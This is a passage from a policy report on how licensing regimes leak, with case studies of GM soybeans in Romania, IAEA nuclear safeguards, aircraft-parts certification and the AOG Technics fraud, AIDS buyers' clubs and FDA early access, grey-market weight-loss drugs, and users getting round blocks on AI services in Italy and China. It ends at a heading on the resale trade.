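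Later reports are also hard to verify. ARC2020, a campaign network, says a Romanian group found farmers growing GM soybeans as late as 2009. In 2014, Greenpeace published results from an Austrian laboratory that were positive for GM soybeans in Botoșani. The county authorities said the national laboratory had found none, but did not release its results.

Odobescu also points to official yields, which rose from 1,820 kg a hectare in 2006 to 2,135 in 2011, although GM soybeans were supposed to yield more. This is weak evidence of illegal planting, because weather varies and the growers who remained after so many had left soybeans may have had better land. More worryingly, the ministry requested no tests for GM soybeans or maize in 2011 or 2012, and the equipment it had bought for about $70,000 sat unused.

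The evidence supports a large drop in planting in Romania, which Rio Grande do Sul never achieved, but it is too limited to show how much illegal planting continued, particularly after 2008. The Romanian government knew who the growers were and stood to gain EU membership by enforcing the ban. Buyers could legally import the same product, and growers could plant other crops. The sources do not show which of these factors mattered most.

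Heavy paperwork could also drive farmers away from a legal GM crop. The EU allowed an insect-resistant maize, and Romanian growers planted 7,166 hectares of it in 2008. They stopped in 2015, mainly because of rules on keeping it separate, certifying it and tracing it, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), a US Department of Agriculture report. The report adds that some of them are still nostalgic for the GM soybeans.

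## Nuclear material and aircraft parts: two licensed technologies that leak little

Romania's inspectors started 2007 with a register of everyone who had lawfully grown GM soybeans. Nuclear inspectors have more information, because most countries must tell them how much plutonium and enriched uranium they hold and where it is. In aviation, each engine part comes with a certificate, and a mechanic may not fit the part without one. The nuclear and aviation systems have each failed badly at least once, but neither has a known illegal trade on the scale of the one that supplies seed for a quarter of India's cotton land.

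### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks civil nuclear sites through a system called safeguards. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, quotes the system's objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to weapons.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope U-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium that is at least 20% U-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacture, though critics argue that a skilled bomb-maker would need much less. IAEA (2025) sets a one-month goal for timely detection of the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

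A country under full safeguards must supply accounting reports, design information for each facility, and access so that inspectors can check both, as IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains in a report on Iran. The accounting itself is simple:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg at the end. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, the missing 0.5 kg is far below the significant quantity of 8 kg and may be only measurement error. Measurement errors matter more in a large plant where plutonium flows through pipes in solution. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

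Inspectors therefore supplement the arithmetic with cameras that record between visits and seals that show if anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector can usually count the container without measuring its contents again.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries had stayed in peaceful use. For another 92 countries, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. That is a much weaker finding, because a country would not declare a secret plant.

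### Reactors in return for inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gives governments a reason to accept inspection. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear power and commits members to sharing the technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but have promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other members think they have broken that promise.

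Exporters generally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards, which include inspections, so refusing them makes a civil programme much harder to build. A government that wants nuclear electricity has a legal way to get it, whereas Indian farmers who wanted herbicide-tolerant cotton had no legal version to buy. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

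The bargain's effect is hard to measure, since many members would never have wanted a bomb. It also did not stop some countries that wanted one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

International inspection also does not cover most of the world's weapons-usable material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts, puts the total at about 1,810 tonnes, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Much of this material is in weapons or available for them. Governments declare about 379 tonnes of plutonium as civilian, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), but only about 146 tonnes of that is under IAEA or European safeguards. The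 countries that hold the rest have to protect it with their own guards and locks.

### Stolen material, mostly in grams

Safeguards are meant to catch a government diverting its own material. The IAEA tracks theft and smuggling separately, in its Incident and Trafficking Database. 145 countries report to it voluntarily. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most involved other radioactive material, such as the sources in hospital and industrial equipment, or contaminated goods and scrap.

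The totals to 2025 in this table come from Nuclear Engineering International, and the earlier breakdown by material comes from IAEA (2019).

| Type of incident | 1993–2025 | 1993–2018 | Highly enriched uranium (to 2018) | Plutonium (to 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 285 | 12 | 2 |
| Intent unknown | 1,120 | 965 | 3 | 1 |
| Probably neither | 3,147 | 2,247 | 18 | 1 |
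| All incidents | 4,626 | 3,497 | 33 | 4 |

Excluding the small plutonium sources in instruments and smoke detectors, highly enriched uranium or plutonium turned up in 37 of the 3,497 incidents up to 2018, or about 1%. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the most recent in 1994.

Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database happened during authorised transport. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year. About 400 transport thefts in 33 years is about 12 a year, or less than one reported theft per million shipments at today's volume. Most of the stolen items were industrial or medical sources, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value.

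In one of the more serious thefts, an engineer at Luch, a research institute near Moscow, smuggled out 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over five months in 1992, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. Police arrested him on suspicion of stealing equipment and only then discovered the uranium. The institute's records had apparently not revealed the theft. IAEA accounting might not have detected it either, since he took far less than a significant quantity.

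The engineer had no buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. This lack of buyers may explain the small scale of nuclear smuggling as much as any control does. A cotton grower can plant a packet of illegal seed and sell the harvest, but hardly anyone can make use of a few grams of plutonium.

### A. Q. Khan sold the method

The worst failure of nuclear controls involved very little nuclear material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate U-235 from the heavier, more common U-238. Khan took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant for its weapons programme.

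From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They worked through traders and engineering firms in countries including Malaysia, Switzerland, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Many parts also had civilian uses, and some firms said they had not known what they were making.

In October 2003 Western governments had the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts on their way from Malaysia to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and handed over what it had bought, including drawings of a nuclear weapon. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

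The network supplied Libya with some uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, but it was far below weapons grade. The network's main products were drawings, machine parts and advice, which a plutonium account does not record. A seller can sell the same drawing more than once. Investigators later found electronic weapon designs on computers in Switzerland and could not determine how many other copies existed.

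Khan's customers still had to make their own bomb material. Libya dealt with the network for years but never got an enrichment plant running. Iran's first working centrifuges followed Khan's design, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

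Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. A year later it reported that it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. In November 2026 inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites, and the agency did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month, but its inspectors had by then been shut out for 17. None of this shows that Iran has moved the uranium into a weapons programme. The agency had a precise figure from its accounts for the uranium it needed to find, but it could not get access to check.

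### A certificate for every bolt

An airliner needs several approvals before it carries passengers. The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer has to show the regulator, through calculations, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets published safety standards. Engines need their own type certificates. A separate approval covers the factory, and each finished aircraft gets an airworthiness certificate that remains valid only while the operator maintains the aircraft properly.

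The controls extend to spare parts, as the judge explains in a British fraud case (Picken, 2026, *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*). Before a new part leaves an approved factory, an approved inspector checks it and signs a release certificate. The certificate lists the part, its maker, the inspector's name, the factory's approval number and a unique tracking number. The issuer keeps a copy, so a later buyer can ask whether the certificate is genuine. An approved workshop issues a new certificate after a repair. Nobody may put a part into service without a certificate, and an operator who finds a suspect part in an engine must replace it immediately.

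Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries generally recognise each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Some regulators, including those of the United States and the EU, have also agreed to rely on much of each other's work when they approve a new design. A manufacturer can therefore sell in many countries without repeating every test. It would gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because airlines elsewhere could not fly its aircraft.

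Recognition can also spread a regulator's mistakes. Other countries relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019. European officials then reviewed the redesigned flight controls themselves before letting the plane fly again.

### Why buyers want the paperwork

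Regulators cannot watch every workshop, but airlines, leasing companies and insurers have their own reasons to insist on certificates for parts. An airline that fits an undocumented part risks having the aircraft grounded. Leasing companies own about half the world's airliners, and they want full maintenance records when an airline returns one because the next customer will ask for them. Insurers usually require the airline to keep the aircraft airworthy under the regulator's rules, so a part without papers could put the airline's cover at risk.

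Because of these demands, parts without a manufacturer's certificate are worth less and harder to sell, as Picken notes. In Gujarat, by contrast, nobody asked to see the seed packet, and a farmer could sell cotton grown from illegal seed for the same price as any other cotton.

But if a certificate adds that much to the value of a part, somebody will be tempted to forge one.

### AOG Technics

Jose Zamora sold aircraft parts with forged certificates from January 2019 to July 2023. He ran his company, AOG Technics, from a home office in Surrey, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. The payroll listed only Zamora, his wife, her brother and the family's nanny. Customers received emails from a sales executive called Johnny Rico and a quality director called David Stevens, neither of whom seems to have existed.

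Most of the parts were for the CFM56, an engine that powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. An employee of the Portuguese airline TAP sent Zamora copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates, and Zamora altered them and attached them to parts of unknown origin. From April 2020 he made his own with the help of a graphic designer. The forgeries imitated documents issued under American, British, EU, Chinese and Singaporean rules, and Picken describes them as almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates.

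AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, roughly 90% of its revenue. The parts averaged about £115 each, and many were small items such as bolts, washers and seals.

TAP discovered the fraud more or less by accident. Its maintenance division had been buying from AOG since April 2022. In early 2023 it was discussing the correct configuration of some turbine dampers with the engine's manufacturer, CFM International. That June, TAP mentioned that it had also received dampers from AOG and sent the certificate details. CFM and Safran, one of its two parent companies, replied that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate did not work there.

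"David Stevens" asked TAP to send the parts back so that AOG could investigate, but TAP kept them in quarantine and told the UK's Civil Aviation Authority in July. In August the British and EU regulators asked the industry to check its records for anything from AOG and to verify each certificate with the organisation named on it. According to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*, the safety alerts effectively grounded aircraft that had the parts installed.

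TAP's workshop had fitted AOG parts in 52 engines. American Airlines found them in 28 engines, although it had bought them through other suppliers and had never dealt with AOG. It put its costs at $29.2 million, including $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines.

The Serious Fraud Office identified losses of £39.3 million at companies that had bought about £4.38 million of parts from AOG, a ratio of roughly nine to one. Zamora's lawyer warned that some of the losses might overlap, but even half that ratio would explain why airlines care about the paperwork for a part as small as a washer.

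Zamora said he had believed all the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety problem with any. Picken replied that nobody could know whether they met the standard, because no approved inspector had vouched for them. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025. In February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from running a company for eight years, leaving compensation and confiscation for later hearings.

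Any customer could have caught Zamora by asking the manufacturer whether a certificate was genuine. Picken's account mentions nobody doing so before June 2023. That check was probably as cheap as the gene test at Brazil's grain elevators, but AOG's customers seem to have been satisfied with a certificate on file.

### How much went unnoticed?

People discovered both the Luch theft and the AOG fraud while looking into something else, so similar cases have probably escaped notice. Authorities have detected 14 trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium. If they catch half of all such cases, the total is 28, and if they catch one in ten, it is 140, but nobody knows what share they catch. The IAEA says the number of successful sales is also unknown, and that in some cases the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger unsecured stock.

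The number of incidents in the database depends partly on how hard countries look and how willing they are to report. Reports of stray radioactive material rose between 2003 and 2005 as countries installed more radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards, and a spike in 2006 came from one country changing how it reported incidents. Only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported any incidents in 2025. NTI points out that only participating governments and certain international organisations have access to the full records, so outsiders cannot check them.

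The long-term fall in incidents involving nuclear material is stronger evidence that little leaks than the low total is, because better detection should have pushed the number up, as it probably did for other radioactive material. But highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and is easy to shield, so border detectors may miss much of what passes them.

Scarcity probably did more than international accounting to keep nuclear leakage low. Most weapons-usable material is outside IAEA safeguards, yet the known thefts from those stocks are also small. A thief who wants more plutonium has to steal more or build a reactor and an extraction plant. Designs and equipment were easier to copy, and A. Q. Khan's network got them to three countries.

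In aviation, buyers' refusal to accept uncertified parts probably mattered most. Zamora had to deceive his customers, and when they learned the truth they removed the parts at great expense. Indian farmers, by contrast, kept buying illegal cotton seed after the government found out. Customers would help enforce a licence for AI models only if they too had something to lose by using an unapproved model.

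The evidence that aviation leaks little is strongest for whole aircraft, because an unapproved airliner would be hard to hide from airports and air traffic controllers. Small parts are easier to hide. In the AOG case, thousands of engine parts with forged papers passed for genuine until a customer happened to mention some dampers. We cannot tell from this case what share of small parts has false papers, because a forged certificate causes no visible trouble while the part works.

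## Medicines: how legal early access drew patients back from underground supply

In the 1980s, AIDS patients in the United States knowingly took unapproved drugs because the disease killed most people who had it. The FDA, whose approval process is the usual model for proposals to license AI, did not approve a drug against HIV until March 1987. Many patients turned to buyers' clubs, non-profit groups that pooled members' money to import medicines or have them made.

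### Tijuana, egg lipids and bootleg ddC

Lyle Chan, who organised a Sydney club, dates the start of the trade to 1984 in *Day Of The Hivid* (2024), a memoir and 1992 speech. Californians with AIDS drove to Tijuana for ribavirin and isoprinosine, which Mexican pharmacies sold over the counter. Dextran sulfate from Japan came next. In 1987 the clubs could not find a supplier of AL-721, a mixture of egg lipids, so they made it themselves with kitchen equipment. Chan says researchers later discredited all of these treatments.

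One club, the People With AIDS Health Group in New York, served thousands of clients within two years of its founding, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Network Set to Import AIDS Drugs That Are Not Approved by FDA*. In March 1989 the group announced a nationwide network to import prescription drugs, including fluconazole, which treats a deadly form of meningitis and which doctors in England and France could already prescribe. Dorf, in *Managing Your Own Survival*, a student essay based partly on 1992 newspaper reporting, says the Dallas club offered as many as 112 unapproved substances.

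The FDA mostly let the clubs operate. It allowed people to import up to three months' supply of unapproved drugs at a time by post for their own use if they named an American doctor who would oversee the treatment, according to Mother Earth News' *Foreign Mail Order Drugs*. When the New York network opened, an FDA spokesman said this policy was "for individuals, not organizations", but added that the agency mainly wanted to keep drugs from arriving by the truckload.

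The clubs' best-known drug was ddC, an antiviral owned by the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche. Early reports in 1990 suggested that ddC combined with AZT, then the only approved drug against HIV, worked better than AZT alone. Activists asked Roche for wider access and Roche refused, so underground suppliers began making ddC. Chan puts the number of American users at over 3,000 by June 1991. By the following February there were 8,000 to 10,000, according to The Pharma Letter's *US FDA BANS COPIED ZALCITABINE* (1992), and a month's supply cost about $50.

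In January 1992 FDA investigators seized batches of the clubs' ddC, and in February the agency reported that the capsules contained between zero and twice the stated dose, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten*. Dorf writes that all the clubs had laboratories test their products, but this was evidently not enough for ddC. The Pharma Letter reported that the FDA had banned the copies, while sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning* said the agency did not intend to stop the clubs. The FDA seems to have targeted bad capsules rather than the clubs themselves. Chan's supply resumed within weeks from a new manufacturer. The FDA also urged Roche to widen its legal programme, and Roche agreed to let patients take ddC with AZT.

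### Shortening the wait

In 1980, a new drug took an average of ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy (Nichols, 1991, *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*). Companies first tested it for safety in a few dozen people (phase 1), then for effectiveness in a few hundred (phase 2), then in up to several thousand (phase 3). The FDA then took close to three years to review the results.

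Doctors had long been able to phone the FDA and ask for an experimental drug for a dying patient. In 1987 the agency turned this custom into a written rule on treatment use. A company could supply a drug to patients with a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, provided there was evidence that the drug "may be effective", controlled trials were under way or complete, and the company was seeking approval. By March 1990 the FDA had accepted 18 programmes, through which almost 20,000 patients had received drugs. Patient groups complained that the FDA demanded nearly as much evidence as for full approval, so most programmes supplied drugs only while the agency reviewed a finished application.

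A 1988 plan let companies skip phase 3 for drugs that improved survival in phase 2. AZT had already skipped phase 3. In its phase 2 trial, 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of 145 on AZT. Its maker applied for approval in December 1986 and had it by 20 March 1987.

The parallel track opened access earlier still, at about the start of phase 2, for people with HIV who could not join a trial and had no other treatment. Researchers feared that nobody would volunteer for a trial, and risk getting a placebo, if they could get the drug elsewhere. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, describes how activists persuaded Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, that trials and wider access could coexist. Some patients were joining trials just to get the drug and then ignoring the rules, so a separate supply might improve the trials' data.

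The idea was tested with an antiviral called ddI from autumn 1989, before the government had written the policy. By June 1990 more than 9,000 patients were getting ddI through early access and about 1,000 had enrolled in its trials, according to Medtech Insight's *DDI EXPANDED ACCESS PROGRAM MAY BE AFFECTING ENROLLMENT*. The trials needed 2,600. Researchers reasonably worried that early access was drawing volunteers away, but the shortfall does not prove it, because the trials had started several weeks after the early-access programme. The programme eventually supplied ddI free to over 23,000 people before approval, and NIH, the government's medical research agency, says the safety data helped speed the FDA's decision.

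In 1992 the FDA formally introduced accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug before trials had shown whether patients lived longer. The agency could rely on a surrogate marker, a measurement that it expected to predict a real benefit. For HIV the marker was usually the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. After approval, the company had to finish the trials that would show whether patients did better. Roche applied for approval of ddC with AZT in April 1992 and got it on 19 June.

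Congress addressed the queue for ordinary drugs that autumn with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. The agency also committed to review deadlines, which by 1997 were 12 months for most standard applications and six for urgent ones. By the end of the decade, the median new drug spent about a year in review. A drug isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses its deadline, but companies and Congress can cite the missed date when they complain about delays.

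### Did legal access empty the clubs?

The user-fee law came too late to affect the ddC trade. Chan says underground manufacture stopped when the FDA approved the drug in June 1992. Better treatment cannot explain why it stopped, because the first protease inhibitors, the drugs that made HIV survivable for most patients, came more than three years later. But approval was not the only influence. Some clubs considered selling bootleg ddC after approval because uninsured patients could not afford Roche's version. Jim Corti, who made the bootleg drug, had always wanted to stop once the FDA approved ddC, and he knew that Roche would not tolerate a copy of a drug it had just begun to sell.

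Money therefore mattered even in the case that best supports early access. Roche kept giving free ddC to patients from its original early-access programme and said that some uninsured people might also qualify, according to Medtech Insight's *ROCHE’s HIVID (ddC) ADDITIONAL DATA AT LEAST 6-12 MONTHS FROM REVIEW*. Since 1990 the government had funded programmes that buy HIV drugs for people with little or no insurance. Without this help, approval might have left more patients looking for a cheap copy.

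The design of the legal programmes also mattered. The ddI programme was open to patients who could not tolerate AZT or were getting worse on it. Roche's first ddC programme, which began in June 1990, initially required patients to be intolerant of ddI as well, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported. Roche dropped that condition in September, but the programme was still only for patients who could not tolerate AZT or whom it had failed, which excluded people who wanted to take ddC together with AZT. Some local ethics boards also took four to seven months to approve a patient, according to Pink Sheet's later report on the changes Roche made after a boycott. The Pharma Letter describes the thousands on bootleg ddC as people who did not qualify for Roche's programmes. Chan's history of the underground does not list ddI among the clubs' drugs. Part of the contrast may be because ddC was easy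 to make, but a legal programme can hardly replace underground supply if it excludes most of the people who want the drug.

Thousands of Australians took ddC, but only about 700 got it through Chan's club in Sydney. The rest used clinical trials or Roche's own programme. Chan tried to place each new client with Roche first and supplied the bootleg version only as a last resort. The Australian regulator then approved ddC with AZT, but only for patients with low CD4 counts who had taken AZT for less than 12 months. All 400 people taking the combination had been on AZT for longer, so they were due to lose access when the early-access schemes closed on approval.

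More than a dozen American clubs were still running in about 1997, after the reforms, and some were ten years old, according to POZ's *Not Dead Yet*. Their sales had fallen because members were switching to protease inhibitors, and the clubs increasingly sold cheap supplements and gave advice. Early access had little to do with this switch. Sharp (1997), in *Call To Arms*, reports that the early-access programmes for the first three protease inhibitors took only 4,000, 1,480 and 1,500 patients, many of them by lottery, whereas the programme for an older drug, 3TC, had reached 32,000. Sharp, who ran a San Francisco club, blames accelerated approval for the smaller programmes, arguing that once companies could get to market quickly with less data, they had less reason to give drugs away beforehand.

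Legal access probably ended the underground supply of ddC, while effective, affordable treatment did more to shrink the clubs as a whole. The two explanations overlap, because faster approval also helped protease inhibitors reach pharmacies.

### Approved first, tested later

AZT's fast approval harmed some patients. Two years later, a trial found that patients on half the recommended dose did just as well. Some had suffered unnecessary side effects, and many had paid for twice the drug they needed.

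The FDA's advisers later concluded that the agency should rescind its approval of ddC with AZT, according to Pink Sheet's *ROCHE's HIVID (ddC) IS EQUIVALENT TO ddI AS MONOTHERAPY*. They voted eleven to one to recommend ddC on its own instead, for patients with advanced HIV who could not take AZT or were deteriorating on it. Treatment Action Group's *Stavudine for Everyone* says follow-up data had not confirmed the combination's early promise. Chan maintains that trials eventually proved the combination better than AZT alone. Both could be right about different patients, since people who had taken AZT for years may have had less to gain from the combination. But in 1992 neither the FDA nor the clubs knew which patients would benefit.

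Sometimes the confirming evidence took much longer. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A follow-up trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and makes it easier to withdraw a drug that fails its trial.

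### Weight-loss drugs "for research use"

Retatrutide is an experimental weight-loss injection from Eli Lilly that has helped people in trials lose up to 30% of their body weight. Dozens of companies already sell what they claim is retatrutide online, for as much as $600, according to Reed (2026), in *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy*. Some label it "for research use only" but plainly market it to people who want to lose weight. Buyers are impatient with the trials, not with slow review, since Lilly does not plan to apply for approval until early 2027.

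The size of the trade is uncertain. *How Plans, Clinicians Should Handle Gray-Market Retatrutide* (Stransky, 2026) reports that researchers analysing Reddit posts found 13,589 users who said they were taking retatrutide. That figure leaves out people who take it without posting about it, and nobody checked what was in the vials. The FDA has received at least two reports of deaths connected with bootleg retatrutide, but *Black Market Retatrutide Linked to Multiple Deaths* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that nobody has established whether the product caused them.

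Unlike AIDS patients in 1985, people who want to lose weight have legal drugs available, including Lilly's own Zepbound. Stransky, who founded an online clinic that sells cheaper pharmacy-made versions of weight-loss drugs, calls cost the biggest driver of the illicit market. A patient who loses insurance cover may pay a few hundred dollars a month for a legal drug, while an unregulated product costs about $100. This explanation suits the clinic's business, but it is plausible, since 14% of employers in one survey had dropped cover for these drugs or planned to in 2027. Still, price alone doesn't explain why someone would pay $600 for a vial of unknown origin. Some buyers presumably want retatrutide because they expect it to work better than any legal drug.

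American pharmacies may make copies of an approved drug while it is in short supply, a practice called compounding. From 2022, many compounded the leading weight-loss drugs. The FDA declared those shortages over in late 2024 and early 2025. The retatrutide trade grew rapidly afterwards, so a current shortage is not driving it, although the earlier shortages may have accustomed customers to ordering injections online.

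The FDA has sent warning letters to several sellers and worked with state police forces and prosecutors. Lilly has filed six lawsuits, reported thousands of vendors to the authorities and pressed card processors to stop handling their payments. Reed found that Lilly's efforts had made little difference by August 2026. Payment companies look like a more promising target than websites, since there are far fewer of them.

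In August Lilly also offered retatrutide to a limited number of patients before approval (S K and Beasley, 2026, *Eli Lilly to offer early access to next-gen obesity drug*, Reuters). A small programme is unlikely to draw many buyers away from the websites. The AIDS early access routes were for people with no satisfactory alternative, and most people shopping for retatrutide have one, even if it is weaker or they cannot afford it.

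The FDA is considering a broader legal route for some other peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject hoping to heal injuries or slow ageing. In July 2026 its advisers reviewed seven of them for a list of substances that pharmacies may compound, according to CBS News' *FDA panel reviewing some peptides to consider loosening regulations for unapproved therapies*. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a campaign group, asked the agency in October not to allow this, arguing that the peptides are untested (*PSM files Citizen Petition with FDA to stop unsafe compounding*, 2026). Compounding would give buyers a licensed supplier and probably a more reliable dose. Unlike the parallel track, it would not require a trial to find out whether the drugs work.

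## Blocked AI services in Italy and China

Someone who wants to use a blocked AI model needs only a connection to a server in another country, whereas a buyers' club had to find or make a drug before anyone could take it. When Italy's data regulator had ChatGPT suspended for four weeks in 2023, searches for ways around the block jumped on the first working day. In mainland China, where the American company Anthropic has never offered its model Claude, a trade has developed to resell it.

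### Italy, spring 2023

On 20 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, received a report that a breach had affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On 31 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante said that OpenAI had not given users enough information and had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

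ChatGPT had already been available for four months, so this was not pre-approval. The order applied to OpenAI, not its users, so Italians who reached the chatbot through a foreign server got around the block but did not violate the order.

Fortune (2023) reported that the Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions and a deadline of 30 April. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI agreed to tell people more about how it used their data and to give them more rights over it. The service returned on 28 April. Indian farmers waiting for herbicide-tolerant cotton have never been given such a date.

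Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured how the suspension affected programmers. They collected the public activity of 1,786 developers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared the changes:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (Austria and France after − Austria and France before)

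Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything shared by all three countries, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that without the suspension, Italian output would have changed as output in the other two countries did. The groups did look similar in the days before the suspension.

The researchers' preferred measure was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation normally had about a 2.4% chance of publishing one on a given day. In the first two working days of the suspension, that chance fell by about half, or 1.2 percentage points, in Italy relative to the other countries. Over three later working days, the gap was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from random variation.

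The paper's abstract describes this as a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output, which is too broad. The researchers compared two groups of developers on four measures, and only releases by the affiliated group fell significantly. Even if the suspension had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold about a third of the time, though this figure is rough because the measures overlap. A brief disruption is plausible, but the one significant result could also be due to chance.

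The evidence on evasion is a little stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the suspension. On 3 April, the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another country, were 52 points above the estimate on an index from 0 to 100. They averaged 21 points above it over the week. The study also covered Tor, a free network that hides where a user is. About 10% more Italians than expected entered it through unlisted servers, which are harder to block, while the number using its ordinary servers hardly changed.

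More Italians evidently looked for a way round the block, and some probably found one. But Kreitmeir and Raschky could not see who was using ChatGPT, so their study gives no leakage rate. Developers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT, switching to another tool or doing the work themselves. Their output data also end on 11 April, more than two weeks before the suspension ended.

### China's filing rules

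American developers and the Chinese government both restrict access to American models in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve customers there. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing service to any company more than half owned by firms based in an unsupported country, wherever that company operates, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 article by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab.

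The Chinese rules date from 2023 and cover public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which probably includes most general chatbots. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* describes two procedures. A company that has built or adapted its own model, or runs one independently, must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and complete a security assessment. A company whose app calls a model someone else has filed only needs to register the app with the regulator's local office. Either way, the product must display the model's name and its official number.

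Qian writes that offering a service without the filing and the assessment is illegal. Although "filing" sounds like a notification, this requirement is much closer to pre-approval than the label that Indian seed sellers once had to print.

China's filing process does not appear to be stalled. By 31 October 2026 companies had completed filing for 1,245 services and registration for 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Officials in Beijing said in February that they had cut the average filing time there to two months, partly by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). None of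 the sources gives the number of refusals, so the totals do not show how hard the assessment is to pass.

Chinese users therefore have many lawful AI services but no lawful way to use Claude. A local app cannot register unless somebody has filed the model behind it, and a developer that refuses Chinese customers has little reason to file.

Qian says that some small businesses and most resellers of foreign models skip registration without punishment, although the risk grows with the size of the business. *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a government campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the two official lists in October. However, the campaign also removed over six million items of illegal content, so the 14,000 may include filed products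 penalised for other offences.

### The resale trade

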